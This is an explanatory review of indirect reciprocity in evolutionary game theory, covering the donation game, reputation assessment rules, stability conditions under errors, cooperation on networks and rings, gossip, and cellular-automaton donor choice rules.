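# Reputation-based cooperation among neighbours: how local interaction and rules for choosing recipients change indirect reciprocity

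## The donation game, reputation and neighbours

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. Someone helps a stranger, others hear about it, and later a third person, who gained nothing from the original act, helps the helper. In direct reciprocity, the same two people meet again and the recipient returns the favour. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term "indirect reciprocity" and argued that it is the basis of moral systems. It is now one of the main explanations for why people help others they will probably never see again.

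In most of the theory, anyone can meet anyone. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but much everyday help goes to neighbours and colleagues, and people tend to favour their own group or those of higher standing. A smaller set of models therefore places agents on a line, grid or network, or changes how donors choose whom to help. Some of the results conflict. Some of these conflicts are real, but others arise because models called "local" can restrict different things, so the definitions need care.

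### A single round

The standard model is the donation game. Two agents meet, and chance makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can either give the recipient a benefit b, at a smaller cost c to itself, or do nothing. If b = 5 and c = 1, a donor who helps ends at −1 and the recipient at 5. If the donor refuses, both stay at 0. Helping makes the pair better off by 4, but the recipient gets all of the benefit. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) draws the usual conclusion that a donor who plays only once does better by refusing.

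Nothing changes if both agents get a turn, each deciding whether to help without knowing what the other will do. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, Phelps (2016) treats this version as a form of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in which self-interest leads both players to a poor result. With b = 5 and c = 1, one agent's payoffs are as follows.

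| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent helps** | 4 | −1 |
| **Agent refuses** | 5 | 0 |

Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets 1 more by refusing, because it saves the cost of donating. If both agents refuse for this reason, each gets 0, when each could have had 4 if both had donated.

### What reputation adds

We now add a third agent and a second round. Ann, Ben and Cleo all start with good reputations. In the first round Ann is the donor and Ben the recipient, and Cleo finds out what Ann does. In the second round Cleo is the donor and Ann the recipient. Cleo is a discriminator, which means she helps recipients with good reputations and refuses those with bad ones.

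If Ann refuses Ben, she avoids losing 1, but her reputation turns bad and Cleo refuses her. Ann ends with 0. If Ann helps Ben, she loses 1, keeps her good reputation and receives 5 from Cleo, which leaves her with 4. Refusing is the better choice in a single round, but here it leaves Ann 4 worse off than helping. Cleo punishes Ann even though the refusal did not harm Cleo, while Ben does nothing and need never meet Ann again.

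The example favours the theory because Ann is a donor first and a recipient afterwards. In the opposite order, nobody could have punished her. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, point out that an agent with only two turns in a lifetime has a one-in-four chance of taking them in the order that makes punishment possible. Cooperation could still win in their simulations with about two turns per agent, though the benefit there was ten times the cost. The example also assumes that Cleo knows what Ann did. If Cleo often fails to find out and gives people the benefit of the doubt, refusing can again be the better choice for Ann. How often Cleo must fail to find out for this to happen depends on the ratio of b to c.

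Cleo's refusal to help Ann may affect Cleo's own reputation too, because others may hear about it. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trace chains of this kind in *The Reciprocity Gradient*. An agent's act changes its reputation, the new reputation changes how a later partner treats it, and that partner's act changes the partner's own reputation. The chain has no fixed stopping point. The payoffs don't determine whether Cleo's refusal makes her look fair or mean, so the model also needs a rule for how people judge each other's acts.

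### Choosing and judging

Donors use a donor choice rule, which many papers call an action rule, to decide whom to help, given the reputations involved. Observers use an assessment rule to decide whether the donor's action makes the donor's reputation good or bad. Theorists usually call the two rules together a social norm.

Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, illustrate the division with a donor, Alice, whose reputation is good, and a recipient, Bob, whose reputation is bad. Under her choice rule, Alice helps someone like Bob with probability 0.7, but this time she refuses. Observers then use the assessment rule to give Alice a new reputation based on her previous reputation, Bob's reputation and her refusal. Murase and Hilbe also let observers revise their opinion of Bob, but in most models only the donor's reputation can change.

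If donor and recipient can each have a good or bad reputation, a donor can face four situations. The donor either helps or refuses in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 donor choice rules. Observers face eight situations, because each of those four can end in help or refusal, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. Together they make 4,096 pairs, the figure in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021).

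The discriminator's choice rule depends only on the recipient's reputation, while other donor choice rules also depend on the donor's own. Under in-group bias, when groups are defined by reputation, donors help recipients whose reputation matches their own. Under rank-based donation, they give only to recipients whose reputation equals or exceeds their own, and under the feudal rule, only to those with a higher reputation. Any of these choice rules can be combined with any assessment rule, and a result about feudal giving may change if observers use a different assessment rule.

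Cooperation seems to require donors to pay some attention to the recipient. Nowak and Sigmund gave each agent an image score, which rises by one when the agent helps and falls by one when it refuses. When donors in their simulations considered only their own score, agents cooperated in less than 0.1% of interactions. When donors also considered the recipient's score, agents cooperated in 55% to 80% of interactions, depending on how donors combined the two scores and how much they knew.

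The two rules also differ in who can change them. A single agent can adopt a new donor choice rule, but it cannot by itself change how a whole community judges. Glynatsi and colleagues, who assume that everyone shares the same opinions, therefore test a norm by asking whether a rare agent with a different choice rule would earn more while everyone else judges as before.

### Four assessment rules and justified defection

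*The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017) compares four assessment rules common in the literature. The entries below give the donor's new reputation.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
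| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

In every row of the table, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. The rules differ only in whether helping a bad recipient is good or bad, and whether refusing one is good or bad. This gives four possible rules, all of which are in the table. Image scoring is a first-order rule because it depends only on the donor's action. The other three are second-order rules because they also depend on the recipient's reputation. Third-order rules add the donor's previous reputation.

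Most of the argument concerns the last column. A refusal to help a bad recipient is a justified defection if it leaves the donor with a good reputation. Simple standing and stern judging allow justified defection, but image scoring and shunning do not.

When Cleo refuses Ann, Cleo's reputation turns bad under image scoring, just as Ann's did when Ann refused Ben. Cleo saves 1 by refusing but may lose 5 when she next meets a discriminator. She therefore has a good reason to help Ann, and if enough donors reason this way, refusals like Ann's go unpunished. Nowak and Sigmund recognised this problem, noting that discriminators lower their own scores when they punish others. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, attribute the problem to image scoring's use of the action alone, which leaves observers unable to tell a refusal that punishes a bad recipient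 from one that exploits a good one.

Under simple standing, Cleo keeps her good reputation whether she helps Ann or refuses. Under stern judging, she has to refuse, because helping Ann would give her a bad reputation. Under shunning, the harshest of the four rules, being paired with Ann by chance gives Cleo a bad reputation whatever she does. She can recover only by meeting a recipient with a good reputation and helping them.

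These differences matter most when people make mistakes. Sasaki and colleagues give an example with discriminators on a ring of eight agents, each with four neighbours. Agent Z means to help W, who is good, but accidentally fails. Z's reputation turns bad, and Y then refuses to help Z. Under simple standing, Y's refusal is justified, so Y stays good, X helps Y, and the refusals stop. If observers used image scoring instead, Y would also turn bad, X would refuse Y, and refusals would spread from agent to agent. Theorists came to doubt image scoring for much the same reason. Later models, reviewed in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, showed that it does not keep cooperation stable when donors sometimes fail to give intended help.

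In *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations*, Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda (2013) cite laboratory experiments in which subjects seem to use image scoring, and they call the gap between those experiments and the theory a puzzle. Glynatsi and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether people regard justified punishment as truly justified. The rules that do best in the models may well not be the ones people apply.

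The "leading eight" are the norms, out of the 4,096 pairs, that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found to keep cooperation almost complete and to withstand any rare agent with a different donor choice rule, provided that errors are rare and everyone shares the same opinions. Under all eight, good donors help good recipients and may refuse bad ones without harming their own reputation, while bad donors can regain a good reputation by helping someone good. According to *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), simple standing and stern judging are the only second-order rules among the eight.

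### Who meets whom

In a well-mixed population, every pair of agents is equally likely to meet. In the basic simulation of Nowak and Sigmund (1998), 100 agents formed 125 random pairs per generation, so each agent had two or three turns and almost never met the same partner twice. Tanabe and colleagues assume an infinite population, in which no pair plays more than once. This assumption rules out direct reciprocity, so any cooperation has to come from reputation.

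In a structured population, agents meet, observe or copy only certain others. Martin Nowak and Robert May had already studied cooperation on a grid in *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (1992). Their agents had no reputations and played the prisoner's dilemma with the agents in adjacent cells. Cooperators and defectors could coexist, even though a defector always does better than a cooperator against the same opponent. Reputation and local interaction were therefore first studied separately.

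Researchers usually measure how local a network is by its node degree, k, the number of neighbours each agent has. Sasaki and colleagues arranged 400 agents on a ring and varied k from 2, where each agent deals only with the two beside it, up to nearly the whole population. Each agent had 50 turns as donor in a generation, or about 25 turns with each neighbour when k = 2 and about one turn for every eight possible recipients when everyone is a neighbour.

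Small neighbourhoods thus bring back the repeated meetings that random pairing was meant to remove. With k = 2, about half of a neighbour's decisions as donor affect the same agent that will later judge whether to help it, which makes indirect reciprocity hard to distinguish from direct reciprocity. Phelps modelled groups in which agents could use either, and found that direct reciprocity persists alongside indirect reciprocity in groups of intermediate size. Some of the cooperation in a local model may depend more on agents' past dealings with each other than on reputation.

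### Who agrees with whom

Under public assessment everyone shares one opinion of each agent, while under private assessment observers judge separately and may disagree. Sasaki and colleagues model both. In their public version, one representative observer judges each act, sometimes wrongly, and the whole population adopts the verdict. In their private version, all the other agents watch the act, but each judges it alone and makes mistakes independently.

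Shared mistakes are less harmful than one might expect, because people still agree on who deserves help. Private mistakes can lead to further disagreements. Suppose that a fourth agent, Dan, misreads what happened between Ann and Ben and believes that Ann helped. When Cleo refuses Ann, everyone else sees a justified defection, while Dan sees Cleo turn away an agent in good standing. Under either simple standing or stern judging, Dan now thinks badly of Cleo, so he disagrees with the others about both Ann and Cleo. If someone then refuses Cleo, Dan will approve and the others will not. Image scoring avoids this particular problem because observers ignore the recipient's reputation.

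*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how such disagreements can multiply and weaken the leading eight, which Ohtsuki and Iwasa had tested under public assessment. In the worst case, according to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, a population may split into subgroups with little or no cooperation between them.

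Agents can also disagree because they lack information, even when no one makes a mistake. In a second version of their model, Nowak and Sigmund let only the recipient and about ten random onlookers learn of each act, so agents held different scores for the same person. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average when there were 20 agents, 47% when there were 50, and 18% when there were 100. Ten onlookers are half of a population of 20 but a tenth of a population of 100, so in the larger groups most donors had no record to go by.

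### Three kinds of locality

Those onlookers could be anyone. Nowak and Sigmund limited how much each agent knew without giving any agent neighbours, which is why "local" needs to be separated into three meanings.

Local interaction limits whom a person plays with. People lend a ladder to their next-door neighbours but seldom to someone across town. Local information limits whose reputation a person can learn. For example, a babysitter's good reputation may not spread beyond the street. Local imitation limits whose strategy a person can copy, as when a new employee learns how much colleagues help each other by watching the people at the nearest desks, and never sees how other departments behave.

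In ordinary life the three often go together, but not always. For example, a taxi driver may work in a single town but have a rating that anyone in the world can read. The models also combine them in different ways.

| Model | Whom agents meet | Whose reputation they can know | Whose strategy they can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowak and May | Neighbours on a grid | Nobody's | Neighbours' |
| Nowak and Sigmund, basic version | Anyone | Everyone's | Anyone's |
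| Nowak and Sigmund, with onlookers | Anyone | That of agents whose acts they received or happened to see | Anyone's |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Neighbours on a ring | Everyone's | Neighbours' |

In the last row, agents on the ring give only to neighbours and copy only them, but each keeps an up-to-date opinion of all 399 others. So any cooperation there doesn't show that gossip confined to a neighbourhood would be enough to sustain it.

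Direct evidence shows that the restrictions have different effects. In *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, Righi and colleagues (2021) varied the reach of reputation and the reach of evolution (how far successful strategies can spread). Local evolution sustained cooperation under a wider set of conditions than global evolution did, while local reputation did not hinder cooperation compared with global reputation. If a modeller had switched both from global to local at once and cooperation had risen, the more likely cause would have been agents copying their neighbours rather than the local flow of reputation.

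## Mathematical results for mixed and structured populations

Models of reputation in well-mixed populations and models of networks without reputations each give a simple threshold for the ratio of b to c. In the same case, the ratio can exceed one threshold but not the other.

### How often donors must know a reputation

Ann could profit from refusing Ben if Cleo was unlikely to find out. To work out how unlikely this must be, suppose that everyone in a large well-mixed population is a discriminator and nobody makes mistakes. Each agent is a donor once and a recipient once. A donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q, and helps if it doesn't know.

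All the discriminators have good reputations, so each pays c, receives b and earns b − c. Now add a single defector, an agent that never helps and has a bad reputation. It pays nothing, and only donors who don't know its reputation help it, so on average it earns (1 − q)b. Discriminators do better than the defector if

b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to qb > c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators earn more than defectors only if donors know the recipient's reputation more than 20% of the time. At q = 0.3 a discriminator earns 4 and a defector 3.5, but at q = 0.1 the defector earns 4.5. If b were 2, donors would need to know the recipient's reputation more than half the time. The calculation slightly favours discriminators because it leaves out any help a defector receives before it first refuses to help.

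None of the three kinds of locality applies here. Donors may know little, but they know as much about distant agents as about nearby ones.

The condition also does not cover unconditional cooperators, which help everyone. Without mistakes, they earn b − c, the same as discriminators, because nobody has a bad reputation and so discriminators refuse no one. With mistakes, the two payoffs differ, and the assessment rule determines which strategy earns more.

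### Exact conditions when people make mistakes

Glynatsi and colleagues worked out which norms are stable at any error rate when reputations are public. They start from the value of a good reputation, which is how much more an agent can expect to earn in the long run if its reputation is currently good rather than bad.

For discriminators under a first- or second-order assessment rule, the value of a good reputation is exactly b. A good reputation brings the agent b each time it is a recipient, until its next turn as donor, when observers give it a new reputation that doesn't depend on the old one. The agent is equally likely to be donor or recipient on each turn, so it can expect one turn as recipient before it is next a donor. Under third-order rules, the old reputation can affect the new one, and a good reputation is worth more than b if a bad one is hard to lose.

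Helping pays if it improves the donor's reputation enough to cover the cost:

(chance of a good reputation after helping − chance after refusing) × b > c.

A norm is evolutionarily stable if this condition holds in every situation where donors are supposed to help, and the reverse condition holds in every situation where they are supposed to refuse. Any rare agent with a different choice rule then earns less.

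Let b = 5 and c = 1 again, and suppose observers misjudge 10% of acts. An act that counts as good gives the donor a good reputation with probability 0.9, and an act that counts as bad does so with probability 0.1. The difference of 0.8 is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the donor, minus the cost of 1 if the donor helps. The table applies the condition to the four assessment rules.

| Assessment rule | Net gain from helping a good recipient | Net gain from helping a bad recipient | Agents with good reputations if all discriminate |
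|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Simple standing | 3 | −1 | 90% |
| Stern judging | 3 | −5 | 90% |
| Shunning | 3 | −1 | 50% |

Discriminators need donors to gain by helping good recipients (a positive number in the second column) and lose by helping bad ones (a negative number in the third). Image scoring fails the second condition because Cleo gains 3 by helping Ann, who has a bad reputation. Changing b, c or the error rate doesn't solve the problem, because under image scoring, helping a bad recipient improves a donor's reputation exactly as much as helping a good one. The donor should therefore help both or neither. If it should help both, unconditional cooperators replace discriminators, and defectors can then exploit the cooperators. Theorists call this the scoring dilemma.

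The economists Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*. They argue that image scoring fails to give robust incentives, and that standing rules are not robust in the information they require. In their model, a person's record depends only on that person's past behaviour, not on their partners'.

Shunning passes the stability test, but half of the agents have bad reputations and receive no help, so a stable norm can still produce little cooperation.

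Other mistakes raise the threshold further. Let α be the chance that observers misjudge an act, ε the chance that intended help fails, and δ the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. Stern judging is stable if

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2α)(1 − ε)(1 − δ)].

Simple standing has the same threshold. If all three errors occur 10% of the time, b must be at least about 1.54 times c. If misjudgement is the only error and b/c = 5, both rules remain stable until observers misjudge 40% of acts. The product in the denominator has the same role as q did earlier, because it measures how reliably a good act earns a reward.

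When mistakes are very rare, the leading eight are stable whenever b exceeds c. Glynatsi and colleagues also recover sixteen other cooperative norms, which are stable only when b exceeds 2c. Under those norms, a bad donor refuses even a good recipient and regains a good reputation by doing so. No other norms are both stable and almost fully cooperative, unless observers assign reputations partly at random.

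### Neighbours without reputations

*The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reviews two decades of mathematical results on networks where nobody has a reputation. The best known is the rule, published by Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues in 2006, that cooperation succeeds if b/c exceeds k, the number of neighbours each agent has.

Every agent in this model is either an unconditional cooperator or a defector, and plays with all its neighbours. Under death-birth updating, a randomly chosen agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves. Neighbours with higher payoffs have a better chance. The rule assumes weak selection, so payoffs shift these chances only slightly. It also assumes an infinite population in which all agents have the same number of neighbours and no two neighbours of an agent are neighbours of each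 other (no triangles).

The threshold k comes from clustering. Strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour, so cooperators tend to have cooperators next to them. If x is the share of cooperators in the whole population, Wang and colleagues give the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates as

(k − 2)x/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

For a defector, the chance that a neighbour cooperates is lower by 1/(k − 1).

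Suppose an agent has died, and a cooperator and a defector next to the empty place compete to fill it. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. On average, the cooperator has (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1 more cooperating neighbour than the defector, which adds b to its payoff. Helping its k neighbours reduces its payoff by kc. The cooperator therefore has the higher payoff if b > kc, which is the rule.

The result depends on how strategies spread. Under pairwise comparison, an agent compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour, and is more likely to copy the neighbour if the neighbour earns more. The competing cooperator and defector are therefore neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector receives b from the cooperator itself. These benefits cancel, so the cooperator earns kc less than the defector however large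 b is, and cooperation loses its advantage. Under death-birth updating, the competitors are two steps apart, so the defector doesn't receive b from the cooperator it competes with.

Both results depend on weak selection. In one example from Wang and colleagues, 10,000 agents on a grid played a prisoner's dilemma under death-birth updating. When payoffs had very little influence on reproduction, one strategy soon took over, much as it would by chance. But when that influence was ten times greater, cooperators and defectors continued to coexist, as they did on Nowak and May's grid.

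In a finite population of N agents, theorists usually say that selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, has a better than 1/N chance of taking over. This is a modest standard, since with 100 agents a chance slightly above 1% is enough. More recent methods give exact answers for finite populations and for networks with triangles, but they require heavy computation, and the largest population that Wang and colleagues found in the literature had about 5,000 agents.

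The b/c > k rule covers local interaction and local imitation but not local information, since agents help or refuse without knowing anything about each other.

### One case, two thresholds

Take b = 5, c = 1 and k = 8. In a well-mixed population with reputations, cooperation is safe from defectors if donors know the recipient's reputation more than 20% of the time. On a network without reputations, cooperation fails, because 5 is less than 8. In the competition for an empty place, a cooperator gains 5 from its extra cooperating neighbour but pays 8 to its neighbours. With four neighbours it would pay only 4, and cooperation would succeed. (On a square grid with eight neighbours per cell the rule is only approximate, because such a grid has triangles.)

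The two thresholds can't simply be combined for discriminators on a network, for example by requiring qb/c to exceed k. The cost kc arises because unconditional cooperators help all their neighbours, including defectors. Discriminators avoid part of this cost by refusing the defectors they recognise. The condition qb > c doesn't apply on a network either, because it compares a defector with discriminators that rarely meet one. If agents copy only their neighbours, the defector should instead be compared with its neighbouring discriminators, which sometimes help it by mistake.

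Suppose, for example, that one defector has eight discriminators as neighbours, and that each pair of neighbours plays once in each role. The defector earns 8 × 5 × (1 − q) = 40(1 − q). Each discriminator next to it earns 7 × 4 = 28 from its other neighbours and loses 1 if it fails to recognise the defector, so it earns 28 − (1 − q) on average. If q = 0.25, discriminators would earn more than defectors in a well-mixed population (4 compared with 3.75), but on the network the defector earns 30 and each neighbouring discriminator earns 27.25.

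The neighbours earn more only if q exceeds about 0.32, a value that neither of the original thresholds gives. This condition applies only to the first step, because the comparison changes once the defector has been copied and defectors sit next to each other. Researchers have therefore relied on simulations, such as those on a ring, to study reputation among neighbours.

### When opinions differ

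The conditions of Glynatsi and colleagues assume that everyone agrees about everyone else. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, study what happens as this agreement weakens. They measure agreement by the chance that one person thinks well of somebody, given that another person does. Under public assessment, this chance is 1. If opinions are independent, for example because only one observer sees each act, it is no higher than the overall share of good opinions.

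A proof shows that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if opinions are independent. A discriminator that thinks badly of a recipient expects observers to approve of a refusal. But if its opinion is unrelated to theirs, it cannot predict what they will think, and to them it seems to help at random. A donor then does best by always helping or never helping, depending on whether the average reward for helping exceeds the cost.

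If discriminators make up the population and h is the share of good opinions, the average reward is

b × [h × (effect of helping a good recipient) + (1 − h) × (effect of helping a bad recipient)],

where "effect" means the change in the donor's chance of a good reputation, compared with refusing.

With a benefit of b = 5, a cost of c = 1 and 10% misjudgements, stern judging and simple standing fail in different ways. Under stern judging, half of all opinions are good. Helping a good recipient raises the donor's chance of being seen as good by 0.8, and helping a bad one lowers it by 0.8, so the average reward is zero and donors should never help. Under simple standing, 75% of opinions are good. Helping a good recipient again raises the chance by 0.8, but helping a bad one has no effect. The average reward is therefore 5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 3, which exceeds the cost of 1, so donors should always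 help. Unconditional cooperators can then displace discriminators and leave the population open to defectors, as they do under image scoring.

The proof covers at most two strategies at a time, so it doesn't rule out lasting cooperation in a mixture of three or more.

Gossip can restore agreement about people's reputations. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) consider a well-mixed population of unconditional cooperators, defectors and discriminators. Everyone plays with everyone else. Each person then judges every donor by one randomly chosen act, so two people may judge the same donor by different acts. After a period of gossip, the cycle repeats until reputations settle.

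Kawakatsu and colleagues show that two forms of gossip are mathematically equivalent when their parameters are suitably matched. In one, people repeatedly adopt the opinions of random peers. In the other, each person adopts the opinion of a single common source with probability Q.

Two people both consult the common source of gossip with probability Q², in which case they agree. Otherwise their opinions are as independent as they would be without gossip. For b = 5, c = 1, 10% misjudgements and no other mistakes, the model's equations give the following minimum values of Q at which discriminators resist both cooperators and defectors.

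| Assessment rule | Share who must consult the source | Good opinions at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 38% | 56% |
| Simple standing | 85% | 88% |

Stern judging needs less gossip because only defectors threaten it here, and a little agreement makes defection unprofitable. But with only this minimum amount of gossip, donors still refuse to help 44% of the time, and more gossip would make them more cooperative. Under simple standing, discriminators also have to outperform unconditional cooperators, who never risk a refusal that others consider unjustified. Discriminators can do this only if people nearly always agree about who deserves help.

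Biased gossip can help or hurt cooperation, depending on whether it is too kind or too harsh and by how much. In the model, people hold private opinions but can observe or consult anyone, not only their neighbours. Most studies of gossip confined to a network use simulations.

### Judging friends by experience and strangers by reputation

*A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) combines neighbours and reputations in one mathematical model. The table compares this model with the earlier theories.

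| Theory | Local interaction | Local information | Local imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| qb > c, and the exact conditions under noise | No | No | No |
| b/c > k | Yes | No reputations | Yes |
| Independent opinions and gossip | No | No | No |
| Local and global reciprocity | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The population is very large and consists of small neighbourhoods of n agents each. In every round, an agent meets a neighbour with probability λ or a stranger from another neighbourhood with probability 1 − λ. Both then act once as donor and once as recipient. Agents know strangers only by their public reputations, but they also remember each neighbour's latest act towards anyone in the neighbourhood.

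Observers use image scoring to judge acts towards both neighbours and strangers. As before, they misjudge an act with probability α, and intended help fails with probability ε. Nobody who intends to refuse helps by accident, and the results depend heavily on this assumption.

Under the model's main choice rule, agents treat strangers as a discriminator would and neighbours by tit-for-tat. They help a neighbour if that neighbour's latest local act was to help. With n = 2, each agent has one neighbour, and tit-for-tat between neighbours is ordinary direct reciprocity.

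Each agent has one of four statuses, which combine its latest local act A (help or refusal) with its reputation R (good or bad). In the long run, the share of agents with each status satisfies

h(A, R) = λ × L(A, R) + (1 − λ) × h(A) × G(R).

Here L(A, R) is the chance that a donor takes act A in a local meeting and has reputation R afterwards. G(R) is the chance that a donor has reputation R after meeting a stranger, and h(A) is the share of agents whose latest local act was A. A meeting with a stranger can change an agent's reputation, but not its neighbours' memory of its latest local act.

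These shares determine how often agents help each other, and so what they earn per round:

λ × (b × help from neighbours − c × help to neighbours) + (1 − λ) × (b × help from strangers − c × help to strangers).

Kawakatsu and colleagues then place a mutant, an agent with a different choice rule, in a neighbourhood. Because agents copy only their neighbours, the original rule survives if the mutant's neighbours earn more than the mutant.

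Suppose that the mutant is a defector. Its neighbours soon refuse it and each other, so nobody earns anything from local meetings and the outcome depends on strangers. The defector fails if

(1 − λ)(1 − 2α)(1 − ε)b > c.

This condition has the same form as qb > c. Local meetings weaken the defence against defectors because a good reputation is rewarded in only a share 1 − λ of meetings. With b = 5, c = 1 and both error rates at 10%, the condition holds only if λ is below 0.72.

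An unconditional cooperator fails only if local meetings are common enough. It helps its neighbour nearly every time, but the neighbour sometimes refuses in return and saves the cost. The neighbour also earns a good reputation by helping locally, so strangers help it. It refuses most strangers because their reputations are bad. The exact threshold comes from a cubic equation. For the same values and n = 2, λ must be above about 0.55.

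The rule resists both mutants between 0.55 and 0.72. More generally, if each agent has one neighbour, such a range exists whenever b/c > 1/[(1 − 2α)(1 − ε)]. Stern judging has the same threshold if observers never mistake a refusal for help. Kawakatsu and colleagues conclude that combining direct and indirect reciprocity solves the scoring dilemma without a more complicated assessment rule.

However, the stable population hardly cooperates. In the stable range of the example, agents help in only about 3% to 6% of their turns as donor. Sooner or later an agent accidentally fails to help its neighbour. The neighbour refuses in return, and since nobody ever helps by accident, the two never resume helping each other. All the remaining help goes to strangers, and even that depends on observers misjudging refusals as help. Without such mistakes, help would eventually stop.

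The outcome also depends heavily on local imitation. At λ = 0.6, an unconditional cooperator earns 3.01 per round, about fifteen times the roughly 0.20 that an ordinary resident earns. It still fails because its neighbour, the only agent that could copy it, earns slightly more, at 3.12.

Kawakatsu and colleagues describe their test as stricter than the usual one because it counts the takeover of a single neighbourhood as a failure. However, it is more lenient for unconditional cooperators. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary resident could earn more by switching to unconditional cooperation.

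No value of λ keeps out both mutants if each agent has two neighbours instead of one and the rest of the example stays the same. Kawakatsu and colleagues note that the dilemma becomes harder to solve as neighbourhoods grow.

More forgiving rules sustain much more cooperation. Kawakatsu and colleagues also let agents consider a neighbour's public reputation together with its latest local act. Under the most forgiving rule they study, an agent helps a neighbour if either one is good, so a single error seldom ends cooperation between neighbours. With n = 2, λ = 0.5 and both error rates at 1.25%, the model's equations give a cooperation rate of about 95% under this rule, compared with about 1% under tit-for-tat.

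Forgiving neighbours for refusing to help usually raises cooperation more than forgiving them for their bad public reputation, except when errors are rare and agents are already very forgiving. It also matters that forgiveness is selective. Generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes helps neighbours regardless of their record, tends to shrink the stable range because defectors benefit from it too.

At low error rates, the most forgiving rule resists both defectors and unconditional cooperators for some values of λ, with either one or two neighbours per agent. At an error rate of 20%, it fails if each agent has only one neighbour, because a defector gains a good reputation by accident often enough to profit from its neighbour's forgiveness. With two neighbours, the rule is stable because the defector's neighbours keep helping each other and earn more than the defector.

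## Donor choice rules on a line of cells

Most of the models so far compare payoffs to see which strategies survive. A simpler question is how many people end up helping if everyone already follows the same donor choice rule and interacts only with the person on either side. Kowalik, Stokłosa and colleagues (2025) study this in *A Cellular Automata Approach to Donation Game* using a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change state at the same time by one fixed rule.

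Each cell is an agent with a high or low reputation. The two ends of the line are joined, so every agent has two neighbours. In every round each agent acts as a donor, with its two neighbours as possible recipients. Its reputation in the next round is high if it gives to at least one of them and low if it gives to neither. Receiving help has no effect on reputation.

This assessment rule is image scoring with a memory of one act, so no refusal counts as justified. The values of b and c don't matter, because nobody can switch to a more profitable rule. Interaction and information are both local, since a donor needs to know only its own reputation and those of its two neighbours. Agents stay in place and see everything correctly, though Kowalik and colleagues later let them move, make mistakes and reproduce.

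A high reputation means only that the agent donated in the last round, so the share of agents with high reputations is also the share who donated in that round.

### How the rules get their numbers

With one possible recipient there were four situations and 16 donor choice rules. With two neighbours, the donor and each neighbour can be high (H) or low (L), which gives eight situations and 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram (1986), in *Tables of Cellular Automaton Properties*, assigns the situations the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. A rule's number is the sum of the values of the situations in which the middle cell becomes high, which here means that the donor gives.

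Under in-group bias, a donor gives if at least one neighbour has the same reputation as its own.

| Left, donor, right | Value | Does the donor give? |
|---|---|---|
| H H H | 128 | Yes, both neighbours are peers |
| H H L | 64 | Yes, the left neighbour is a peer |
| H L H | 32 | No |
| H L L | 16 | Yes, the right neighbour is a peer |
| L H H | 8 | Yes, the right neighbour is a peer |
| L H L | 4 | No |
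| L L H | 2 | Yes, the left neighbour is a peer |
| L L L | 1 | Yes, both neighbours are peers |

The values of the six situations with a "yes" add up to 128 + 64 + 16 + 8 + 2 + 1 = 219, so in-group bias is rule 219.

The same method gives the numbers for rank-based donation and for the feudal rule, under which only low donors give, and only to high recipients.

| Left, donor, right | Value | Feudal | Rank-based |
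|---|---|---|---|
| H H H | 128 | No | Yes |
| H H L | 64 | No | Yes |
| H L H | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| H L L | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| L H H | 8 | No | Yes |
| L H L | 4 | No | No |
| L L H | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| L L L | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Rule number** | | **50** | **251** |

Under rule 251, agents give unless they are high and both neighbours are low. A low donor gives to two low neighbours because they are its equals. Kowalik and colleagues write that agents under this rule give except when both neighbours are low, which is slightly too broad.

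### Giving to one side only

In six of the twelve rules that Kowalik and colleagues study, donors consider only one neighbour and ignore the other.

| Donor choice rule | The donor gives if | Left neighbour only | Right neighbour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group bias | both have the same reputation | 195 | 153 |
| Feudal | the donor is low and the neighbour is high | 48 | 34 |
| Rank-based | the donor is not high or the neighbour is not low | 243 | 187 |

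The paper assigns rule 187 to left-hand recipients and rule 243 to right-hand ones, but under Wolfram's numbering the two should be swapped. Rule 187 is 255 − 64 − 4, so donors refuse only in the situations H H L and L H L, where a high donor has a low neighbour on the right. The slip doesn't affect how much agents give, because the two rules are mirror images.

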